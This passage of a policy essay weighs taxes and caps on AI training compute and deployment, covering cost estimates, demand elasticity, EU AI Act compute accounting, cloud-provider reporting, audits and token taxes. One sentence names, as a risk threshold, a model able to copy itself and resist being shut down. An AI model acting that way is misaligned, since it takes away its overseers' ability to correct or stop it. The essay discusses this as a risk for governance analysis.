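| Pretraining, cheapest | 3.5 × 10^14 | $1.50 | 120 | 0.7% |
| Pretraining, middle | 2.5 × 10^14 | $2.25 | 253 | 1.5% |
| Middle, with 8-bit numbers | 4.9 × 10^14 | $2.25 | 126 | 0.7% |
| Pretraining, most expensive | 1.5 × 10^14 | $3.00 | 562 | 3.3% |
| Reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^14 | $2.25 | 632 | 3.7% |

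The 8-bit row is cheaper because an H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

These prices date from March 2026 and may be too low. Anthropic told investors that compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute on its multi-year deals. Even at $6 an hour, the run in the first row would cost $417 million, and a 100% tax on it would equal 2.5% of the quarter's revenue.

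At the simplified rate, the tax on this run is $100 million, which is 72% of the run's cost in the first row and 16% in the last. A flat charge per operation is therefore smallest relative to cost for reinforcement learning.

Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so they would owe less. The next generation may owe more. In a reply to backslashN's post, Nesov guessed that a pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. At the first row's prices, that run would cost $2.1 billion, and a 100% tax would equal 12% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company could still pay a tax of that size, but its board would probably discuss it before approving the run.

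### Final runs, experiments and customers

A tax on final training runs would miss most of the compute that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, and that nine-tenths of this spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, rather than to final runs. The estimate is based on figures shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter.

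Denain and Wu found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their research spending when they went public. The table shows what each company would have owed at a 100% tax rate if it had changed nothing.

| Company and period | Final runs as share of research compute | Tax on final runs only | Tax on all research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | $480 million | $5 billion |
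| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | $32 million | $141 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | $27 million | $216 million |

OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion. A 100% tax on the compute for its final training runs would have taken 13% of that, while the same tax on all its research compute would have exceeded its revenue.

The wider tax would still be a heavy burden for Anthropic, even though the company is larger now than OpenAI was then. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If research took just over half, a 100% tax on research compute would have come to about $4.5 billion, or 27% of the company's revenue in those six months. That amount is more than thirty times the tax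 on one run of 10^26 operations.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Neither article gives a share for final runs. The 6% figure suggests that a government could exempt safety research without losing much of the tax base, if it could identify that research.

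These comparisons use dollars. A tax on operations would take less per dollar spent on experiments than on final runs, because experiments waste more chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's experiments had used chips half as efficiently as its final runs, extending the tax from final runs to all research would have multiplied the bill by about 6 instead of 10. The legal definition of the taxable run matters even more, since a developer would have a strong incentive to call part of a final run an experiment.

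### How strongly developers would respond

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e and the tax is a fraction t of the price, developers use (1 + t)^(−e) times as much compute as they would without the tax. With an elasticity of 1, a tax equal to the price would halve the compute they use.

The elasticities in the next table are assumptions. Each cell gives the cut in a run's compute. The time in brackets is how long better algorithms would take to make up for that cut if algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year.

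| Tax | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% (5 days) | 5% (10 days) | 9% (19 days) |
| 100% | 16% (5 weeks) | 29% (10 weeks) | 50% (20 weeks) |
| 1,000% | 45% (4 months) | 70% (8 months) | 91% (16 months) |

A 10% tax would shrink a training run by only about 2% to 9% if the price elasticity of demand for compute is between 0.25 and 1. Halving the run would take a tax of 100% if the elasticity is 1, 300% if it is 0.5 and 1,500% if it is 0.25.

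The evidence from 2026 points to the low end of price sensitivity, at least in the short run. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which was a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A price-sensitive company would have bought less. But Anthropic's revenue grew 47% that quarter, so the purchase may show only that customer demand was growing quickly. Krishna Rao, its finance chief, has said that the company won't let compute for developing models fall below a certain floor, even if customers go short, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

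Contracts also slow the response. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much they will need, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If a tax took effect next year, the chips would already be on order. The tax also wouldn't do much by leaving developers short of cash, since Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute. For a leading company, an elasticity between 0.25 and 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for the first year or two. It should be higher over five or ten years, as contracts expire and developers plan around the tax.

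Developers are also likely to respond weakly to a tax when chips are scarce, because the real cost of using a chip for training is then the revenue it could have earned from customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent less than a third of $8.9 billion on compute to serve customers. Each dollar of that compute therefore brought in more than $5. At that rate, a chip-hour that rents for $2 would earn about $11, so a training run of 69 million chip-hours would give up roughly $760 million in sales. A $140 million tax would add 18% to that cost, compared with 100% of the rental cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, the run would shrink by 8% instead of 29%.

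This calculation uses average revenue, and the last chip-hour probably earns less. It also assumes that demand exceeds supply, which seems to be true for now. Anthropic was limiting its paying customers' use in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. If the shortage ended, the same tax would have more effect.

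Each of these rates implies an estimate of harm. With an elasticity of 0.5, the 300% tax that halves a run comes to $417 million per 10^26 operations. A corrective tax would be that high only if those operations added about a one in 24,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. For the one-in-a-million chance imagined at the start, the tax would be $10 million, or 7% of the run's cost, and the run would shrink by about 3%. Someone who believes that estimate should accept such a small reduction, because nearly all of the run is worth more than the harm it risks. If the chance were one in 1,000, the tax would be $10 billion, or about 7,200%, which is higher than any rate in the table.

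### Run size, timing, number of runs and exit

A developer can respond to the tax in several ways, the most obvious being to change the size of its training run. Developers already do this for reasons other than cost. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it was under strong market pressure and a larger run would have taken longer. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose over that period, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A tax on final runs alone could similarly lead to smaller runs and more experiments.

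A tax may change the date of a training run more easily than its size. Developers would rush to train before the tax began, as they would before any rise in the rate. After that, unless they expected a cut, they would gain little by waiting. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $500 million a month. A $140 million tax equals about eight days of that revenue, so avoiding it would justify a delay of only about eight days. Anthropic's decision to put off its next large run shows that companies can delay, but the decision was voluntary, not a response to price. Delay may also do little for safety if research continues and creates an overhang. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues for slowing software progress as well.

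A proportional tax doesn't favour one run of 10^26 operations over two of 5 × 10^25, because the total tax is the same. It would make near-duplicate models harder to justify. It would also favour extending an old model over starting a new one, because the developer would owe tax only on the added operations. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably already extend old models in this way.

The tax could also make developers leave, and small ones would go first. A 1,000% tax on all research compute would have cost MiniMax $1.4 billion, ten times what it spent on that compute, while a leading company might pay and carry on. A tax that rises faster than compute would reverse this order. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, thezvi proposes such a tax, which would push developers towards smaller models for everyday work. As Sammet and Wale argued, though, better algorithms would erode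 it faster than they would a proportional one.

A government would also need a higher tax rate because developers compete with each other and can train abroad. Albrecht expects an American compute tax to send training runs to Canada or the Gulf states.

### Setting a price or a limit

Because the elasticity is so uncertain, a government that sets a 100% tax doesn't know whether runs will shrink by 16% or by 50%. If it limited compute directly, it would know the quantity but not how much value developers had given up. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that the choice between the two approaches depends on which mistake does more harm.

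Suppose a developer is choosing how much compute to use in a training run, measured in units of 10^26 operations. After chip costs, the developer's gain from additional compute starts at $500 million per unit and falls by $100 million with each unit added. In a second case, which the government considers equally likely, the gain starts at $700 million per unit and falls at the same rate. With a tax of $300 million per unit, the developer uses 2 units in the first case and 4 in the second. With a cap of 3 units, it uses 3 in both.

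If every unit of compute does $300 million of harm, the tax leads developers to use the right amount in both cases. The cap stops the keen developer one unit too early and lets the other go one unit too far, for an average loss of $50 million.

Now suppose the first 3 units are harmless, but the model becomes dangerous at some point between 3 and 5 units. The government considers every position in that range equally likely. Crossing the point brings an expected harm of $2 billion. Under the tax, the keen developer trains with 4 units and has a 50% chance of crossing, so the expected harm is $1 billion in that case and $500 million on average. Including the developers' gains and losses from different run sizes, the cap is better by $450 million. Raising the tax to $400 million per unit would keep even the keen developer at 3 units, but the other developer would then stop at 1 unit, and society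 would lose $300 million on average compared with the cap.

Weitzman's general result for straight-line cases is short:

advantage of the tax = σ² × (b − d) ÷ (2b²)

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about the developer's gains, b is how fast the gain per unit falls as compute grows, and d is how fast the harm per unit rises. The tax does better than the cap when b is larger than d, and worse when b is smaller. In the first example, σ and b are both 100 and d is zero, so the tax's advantage is 50, which matches the $50 million found above. A point at which the danger suddenly jumps works like a very large d, so it favors the cap.

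Catastrophic AI risk may well rise sharply at some threshold, for example where a model becomes able to copy itself and resist being shut down. If it does, and nobody knows where the threshold lies, the case for a cap on training compute is strong. If the danger is mostly misuse that grows steadily with capability, a tax does better. Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk under either policy, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same cap or for the same tax.

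The most detailed recent proposal, from Dean and Larsen, is for companies to cap research that advances capabilities at 15% of their compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect the cap to be enough and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. In their illustrative example, a company begins with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. The cap would cut this to 15% whatever the elasticity, but a tax that did so by price alone would have to be about 330% if the elasticity is 1, about 1,700% if it is 0.5 and about 33,000% if it is 0.25.

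If a cap is set as a percentage of a company's compute, the amount it allows grows with the company. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If spending grew fourfold again and chip prices stayed the same, 15% of next year's compute would equal 60% of this year's.

Supporters of a tax have two good replies. First, a 100% tax on all research compute could raise billions of dollars from a single company in a year, which would pay for a great deal of testing and inspection. Second, after the first year the government would see how far developers had cut back and could adjust the rate. Under a fixed cap, it would learn only that developers wanted more compute than the cap allowed, and developers would have reason to exaggerate what the cap cost them.

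A government could get both benefits from a cap by auctioning permits up to the limit. The auction price would give a rough estimate, now missing, of the tax that would hold training at that level. With so few bidders, though, the price could be well below what compute is worth to them.

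## Collecting the tax: self-assessment, cloud reports and audits

Whether a government sets a tax rate or auctions permits, somebody has to count the operations. Suppose a developer must file a return for a new model with 500 billion weights, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens using 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. The rate is the simplified $1 per 10^18 operations.

### What goes on the return

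Most people would agree that taxable compute includes the operations a developer performs to set or change a model's weights, whether in pretraining, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. They disagree about whether it also includes supporting work, such as making training data, running experiments and training other models that help to train this one.

The European Commission has already had to decide which compute counts toward the AI Act's threshold. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is public. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only teaches its staff something. It can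 also leave out calculations that chips repeat to save memory, and the training of teacher models and of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything a developer spends to produce a model, because each exclusion gives the developer a way to understate the total. They had supported the Commission's draft because it counted teacher models, which the final version leaves out. They would exempt resources that anyone can obtain for free and work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers.

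The table applies both approaches to the example. All the amounts are invented.

| Activity | Operations (10^24) | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60 | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | 5 | Count | Count |
| Repeated calculations to save memory | 20 | Leave out | Count |
| Abandoned pretraining run | 20 | Leave out | Count |
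| Training the teacher model | 40 | Leave out | Count |
| Training the reward model | 2 | Leave out | Count |
| Safety tests | 1 | Leave out | Leave out |
| General experiments | 300 | Leave out | Unclear |
| **Tax** | | **$75 million** | **$157 million, or $457 million with experiments** |

Experiments matter more than everything else combined, and Casper and colleagues call basic research that feeds into later models a grey area. A legislature would have to decide for itself whether to count that research.

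A compute threshold should count the teacher model's compute no matter who paid for it, but a tax also has to avoid charging for the same operations twice. If the developer trained the teacher itself and paid the tax then, adding $40 million to the new return would be double taxation. If the teacher came from a company outside the tax, leaving it out would let the $40 million escape. The law could count the teacher in full and give a credit for any tax already paid on it, much as value-added tax works for a firm's purchases. This would still depend on the developer disclosing that it used a teacher.

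Later fine-tuning raises the question of who should pay. The European Commission treats further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life, so our developer would file a supplementary return. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff for models with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission says few modifications may reach that level today.

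A tax shouldn't copy this rule. If it did, a second company could add almost 2.5 × 10^25 operations to the model in the example and avoid $25 million in tax, and a third company could then do the same. The tax office could instead charge whoever performs each operation, with a small annual exemption so that a university that uses 10^19 operations to adapt a published model doesn't have to file a return for $10.

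### Two estimates of one run

The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate their compute and describes two standard methods. The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is its utilisation. The architecture method starts from the model:

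C = number of training passes × operations per pass

For many language models, training compute is about 6 × P × D floating-point operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.

In the example, N is 30,000, L is 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and H is 989 trillion operations a second, the Commission's figure for an H100. The table gives the results for pretraining alone.

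| Method | Operations | Tax ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | 60 |
| Hardware, measured utilisation of 34.7% | 8.0 × 10^25 | 80 |
| Hardware, assumed utilisation of 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 115 |
| Hardware, chips always at peak speed | 2.3 × 10^26 | 231 |

The figures in the first two rows can differ even if both were reported honestly. To save memory, the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The formula counts six operations per weight for each token, two of them for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two more, which the chips perform but the formula leaves out. These raise the count by a third, or $20 million in tax.

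The 50% in the third row is the figure the Commission assumes in its worked examples. A developer that used it here would pay $55 million more than in the first row, so it would choose the architecture method. A developer whose chips ran at more than 50% of their peak speed might prefer to assume 50%. Some monitoring tools report the share of time a chip is doing any work, which can be 95% even when the chip is running far below its peak speed. Using that figure in the formula would give a tax of $219 million.

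The architecture formula suits models that use all their weights for every token, but many recent models use only some of them. If this model used 50 billion of its 500 billion weights for each token, the formula would overstate the tax tenfold unless P included only those 50 billion.

Specialists get different answers from the hardware formula. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation takes about 60,000 H100 chips. With the Commission's figure for the chip's peak speed, the same calculation gives about 38,000.

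The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is sensible for a threshold, because most models fall well above or below it. Under a tax, a developer that owed about $60 million could report $46 million and stay within the margin. This would break the rule if the developer knew the true figure, but that would be hard to prove.

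A tax office could narrow the margin by asking for two returns. Before the run, the developer would estimate its operations and pay a provisional amount. The Commission already expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run, because they have to plan and reserve the chips. After the run, the developer would file the actual figures from its logs and settle the difference with interest. The House of Commons committee of 1799 proposed a similar arrangement for Scottish distillers.

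### What cloud providers can report

Tax offices trust wages more than tips because employers report wages separately. For a compute tax, the company that rents out the chips is the closest equivalent to an employer. Heim and colleagues interviewed commercial providers and found that they already record which hardware a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Customers can hardly alter those records. Providers also collect data on power use and network traffic to keep their machines running, and some record how busy each chip is.

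Cloud providers normally can't see a customer's code, data or model settings. In the example, the provider could confirm the 30,000 chips and the 90 days, but not the 500 billion weights or the 20 trillion tokens. From the chips and hours alone, it could calculate that the tax was at most $231 million, or twice that if it couldn't rule out that the customer had used the faster 8-bit numbers.

The provider would also have to tell training from inference, because the tax covers only training. Large pretraining runs keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchange little data with the internet, while inference rises and falls with demand. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers mostly ran the test jobs in such studies themselves, so real jobs would be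 more varied. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Reinforcement learning would probably be the hardest to classify, because generating attempts at tasks looks like inference.

Splitting a training run among several cloud companies is a serious problem for a compute threshold, since each company might see only a small part of the run. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which money launderers break up a large payment so that no bank has to report it. They think splitting would be difficult in practice, because a run ten times the threshold would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. A proportional tax gives developers less reason to try, because the total tax stays the same unless a provider fails to report.

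A developer that owns its data centres has no independent party to report on it. Heim and colleagues expect such companies, and cloud providers with close financial ties to a developer, to have strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and a registry of advanced chip sales. The registry would help a tax office most, because the office could compare the chips a company has bought with those on its return.

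Neither American nor European law currently gives tax offices reports from cloud providers on most large training runs. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities, certify their procedures each year and report foreigners' large training runs, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and it would not have covered American developers. A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China required buyers to screen their own customers for unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

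Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or owned by Chinese parents, more than a set amount of computing capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100 chips. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer over several sites. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting chips in other countries.

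To comply with the rule, data-centre operators will have to trace who owns their customers and add up the capacity each one uses, which is much of the work a cloud report for a tax would involve. But the rule concerns capacity, not operations performed, and it doesn't apply to runs by American companies.

In the EU, the developer itself must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It reports the compute to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate. On a $75 million tax bill, that rounding could change the amount owed by half a million dollars.

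### Audits and penalties

Casper and colleagues would require developers to produce an itemised report that regulators can audit. For each activity, the developer would explain its purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. An auditor could check the pretraining entry by asking for the training logs and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor could also pick ten of the 90 days at random and compare the developer's job records with the data centre's electricity use. Power doesn't rise in exact proportion to a chip's work, so this comparison would be better for spotting an undeclared run than for counting operations.

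With so few taxpayers, the office could audit every large return, so penalties would matter mainly for deterring evasion that audits might miss. If a developer hides $20 million of tax and has a 50% chance of being caught, cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty, on top of the unpaid tax, exceeds $20 million. If the chance of being caught is only 25%, the penalty has to exceed $60 million.

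The most developed plan for auditing an AI tax concerns tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, worry that AI companies would under-report by splitting the same text into fewer tokens, hiding reasoning tokens or secretly substituting a cheaper model. They propose three stages:

1. Cloud providers check the company's token count against their own logs, without access to the model.
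2. If that fails, the tax office charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, the company has to show auditors how the model produced its output.

They concede that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so a token tax would for now need the third, which raises concerns about trade secrets. They also accept that a tax on operations may be easier to audit.

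Their second stage might work better for training than for tokens. The tax office could base the standard charge on the most computation the chips could have done. In the example, that charge would be about $460 million, assuming 8-bit numbers. Developers could not run their chips faster than this peak speed, whereas Scottish distillers could work faster than their still licence assumed. A developer could then lower its bill by opening its logs and proving how much computation it actually did. A charge based on average utilisation would be much weaker, because developers with below-average figures would open their logs while the rest kept theirs closed and paid the average.

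Chips may eventually help with auditing. The H100 and several other recent processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can prove to an outsider what code ran without exposing anything else. Heim and colleagues think developers might use it to prove how much compute a training run took while keeping the model and data secret. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in production, and researchers had done less work on applying them to training than to finished models. The proof would cover only the chips that took part, so a tax office would still need to know whether the company had others.

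### Cost, disputes and avoidance

Collecting the tax on the largest runs should be cheap. An audit that took ten specialists six months, at $150,000 each, would cost $1.5 million, or 2% of the $75 million due in the example. For a run of 10^24 operations, the same audit would cost more than the tax. Exempting each developer's first 10^24 operations a year would cost the government at most $1 million per developer and spare most universities from filing. It would also exempt most biological models, although their tax bills would be too small to change much anyway.

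Companies might then split into subsidiaries to claim several exemptions. Casper and colleagues would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, which would deal with the simplest cases.

Irwin, Wu and Barez respond to the objection that a token tax would be a "bureaucratic nightmare" by arguing that the cost of administering it would be tiny compared with the revenue governments stand to lose from automation, though they don't estimate that cost. A training tax would need fewer auditors because it would have fewer taxpayers. But their argument about revenue doesn't apply to a training tax, because its purpose is to reduce risk.

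The number of disputes would depend on how many activities the law leaves out. Under the Commission's list, a developer that relabelled a tenth of its pretraining as experiments would save $6 million. If the law taxed experiments too, relabelling would save nothing, but the developer in the example would owe $375 million instead of $75 million. Exempting safety work would bring back the same kind of dispute on a smaller scale. Casper and colleagues want developers to justify each exemption in writing, because companies can present work that improves a model's abilities as safety work.

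Some avoidance would be legal under almost any definition. A developer could pay people to write training data instead of generating it with a model, which costs more but uses almost no compute. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute. A developer could also train a base model in another country, publish the weights and then treat them as a free resource when it finished the model at home. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.

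Training done entirely abroad is harder to tax. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a compute tax could apply in the same way. The tax office would then have to tax training runs in data centres that its inspectors might have no right to enter. A developer that kept its model out of the country would owe nothing, even if the model put people there at risk.

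### Can anyone define taxable compute?

Albrecht thinks a compute tax would fail at the definition of taxable compute, before any audit. He asks whether it would cover a chip rendering a video game, a laptop running code or a phone correcting someone's spelling. He argues that firms will relabel their compute to escape a narrow definition, while a broad one will tax everything with a processor. He also expects lobbyists to fight for exemptions for medical AI, climate modelling and national security.

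His examples are much less of a problem for a tax on training than for a tax on compute in general. Rendering a game or correcting spelling with a finished model doesn't change a model's weights. A phone that adapted its keyboard to its owner would be training a model, but it would use far less compute than the annual exemption allows. The European Commission's guidelines also show that officials can write a workable definition, including how to treat discarded synthetic data.

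The objection about relabelling is stronger. Developers could avoid tax by relabelling operations as items that the Commission leaves out, and the example's bill ranges from $75 million to $457 million depending on which operations are counted. The Commission could use a loose definition because it mostly uses the count to decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Its guidelines aren't binding, and it says that an exhaustive list isn't feasible because training methods change quickly.

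Developers need more certainty than that before committing to a training run. Lawmakers could fix the list a year in advance and revise it annually. Casper and colleagues recommend revising accounting standards even more often. Developers would then know what they owed, but they would spend each year looking for methods the list had missed. Lobbyists could push for exemptions at every revision, so Albrecht's worry about exemptions would remain even if the definition were sound.

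## Taxing deployment instead: volume of use, number of users and autonomy

Even a perfect count of training operations doesn't measure what people do with a model after training, and much of the risk depends on that. A government could instead tax deployment, the use of a finished model. Faivre and Cen think a charge close to the final user suits harm that grows with use, as long as customers respond to price and can switch to something less harmful. The tax could be based on the volume of use, the number of users or how much people let a model act without supervision.

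### Volume of use

Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a token tax, set as a percentage of what a provider bills for tokens. Only companies above a revenue threshold would pay, and only on final consumption, so a company would owe nothing on a chatbot it sells to another business. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would get a share.

Tokens are an awkward unit to tax because companies split text differently, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Irwin, Wu and Barez therefore want separate rates for each family of models. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked Bloomberg Government how anyone would identify a single token. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids part of the problem, because a company that merged every two tokens into one would probably double its price per token.

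But a percentage tax also weakens one of their arguments for taxing tokens. They point out that if a provider learns to write the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the operations, a tax on operations would halve while a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax would also halve if competition halved the price along with the cost. At the median 73-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, a percentage tax that starts at 10 cents per task would shrink to about a seventh of a cent within a year.

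Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a similar proposal, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 6 August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. According to Osmonbekov (2026), a large AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever was higher. These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises. According to PRIA's online summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the rates depend on U-4, an unemployment measure that includes people who have given up looking for work.

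The money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits and others would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and child care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The House sent the bill to two committees, and PRIA lists no votes on it.

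In an interview reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar says that charging the higher of the two amounts stops companies from lowering their tax by redefining a token. Because the revenue rate is 1.5 times the token rate, the token measure would set the tax only when a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its sales, perhaps because it gave much of its service away. If all of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion counted, the company would owe about $510 million for the quarter. By comparison, a 100% tax on a training run of 10^26 operations would raise about $140 million.

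### If the target were catastrophe

Both proposals address lost work and wages. Casar addresses the most extreme risks in a separate bill, which he and Senator Sanders unveiled in September. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A token tax aimed at catastrophe would need different terms from Casar's. His rate rises with unemployment, but a dangerous model could arrive while unemployment is low. Taxing a percentage of the price makes sense for lost wages, since customers will pay more for AI that replaces more expensive work. It makes much less sense for misuse, because the hacking attempts that AISI tested cost about $10 each on average, and a 3% tax would add about 30 cents.

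The exemptions would also leave some of the riskiest uses untaxed. Irwin, Wu and Barez, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt business use to avoid distorting production, but that includes risky uses such as agents that run a company's servers. For open-weight models, Casar's bill would charge the company that deploys the model only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs, so a criminal who used the same model to attack a hospital would owe nothing.

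Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more basic objection when GPT-4 was the leading model. Brian Slesinsky had suggested a small tax on each API call (a request that a program sends to a model) to discourage people from running models in unsupervised loops. Mowshowitz replied that the tax would fall on everyday use, where the benefit is real and the risk per call is low, and would leave training untaxed.

He also thought it would push people towards more powerful models. For example, a program might complete a task with 50 calls to a small model at 0.2 cents each, or with one call to a large model at 30 cents. The small model is cheaper, at 10 cents. With a tax of 1 cent per call, the small model would cost 60 cents and the large one 31. A 10% tax on the price would keep the small model cheaper, at 11 cents compared with 33.

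Mowshowitz is right about the typical call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed almost a million tool calls, which are actions such as running a program or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If 1% of calls carried all the risk, a uniform tax equal to the average harm would collect 99% of its revenue from harmless calls, and the tax on the dangerous calls would cover only a hundredth of the harm they did.

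The objection has weakened in one respect, because longer reasoning now makes models more capable, so the compute spent on a single task has become some indication of danger. A tax on inference compute would track this better than a tax on billed tokens, because it would include reasoning that customers never see and tokens that companies give away. Mowshowitz himself accepts that a government might add a tax on use to a tax on training, and thinks it should be proportional to compute. But a tax on inference compute would still charge a hospital that summarises a million patient records far more than an attacker who needs one long attempt.

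### Number of users

When many people rely on the same model, harm grows with the number of users. If an assistant gives bad medical advice or a hacker takes control of it, twice as many users means roughly twice as much damage, so a charge per user would track that risk fairly well.

Misuse can work differently, because one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one user in a million would try to cause a pandemic if a model could help. The table shows the chance that a service has at least one such user.

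| Users | Chance of at least one would-be attacker |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 45 million | Almost 100% |

A single tax schedule can't suit both one-off catastrophes and harms like hacking or fraud. If a single attack would be the catastrophe, nearly all the risk is present once the service has a few million users, and the next 40 million add almost nothing. A flat charge per user would then be too low for a small service and too high for a large one. A flat charge fits hacking and fraud better, because each attacker does separate damage and the harm keeps growing with the number of users.

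The EU already bases some duties on user numbers. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the risks they pose to society and pay for independent audits. They also pay the European Commission an annual fee for its supervision. The fee depends on the number of users and is capped at 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss owes nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

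The AI Act uses a much lower number. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it can consider the model's reach, and it presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. If each business had 100 people using the model, there would be 1 million users, which in the table means a 63% chance of an attacker. The AI Act's number therefore suits the risk of misuse better than the 45 million in the Digital Services Act, which Parliament and the member states chose with mass platforms in mind.

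A per-user tax would be easy to avoid, because a company could put its whole staff, or a thousand agents, on one account. A developer that sells through an API often knows its customers but not their customers. The tax would also fall heavily on free services and schools, where each user brings in little money. It would reward a developer for restricting access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2, but it would reward turning away a school just as much as turning away a stranger.

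### Autonomy

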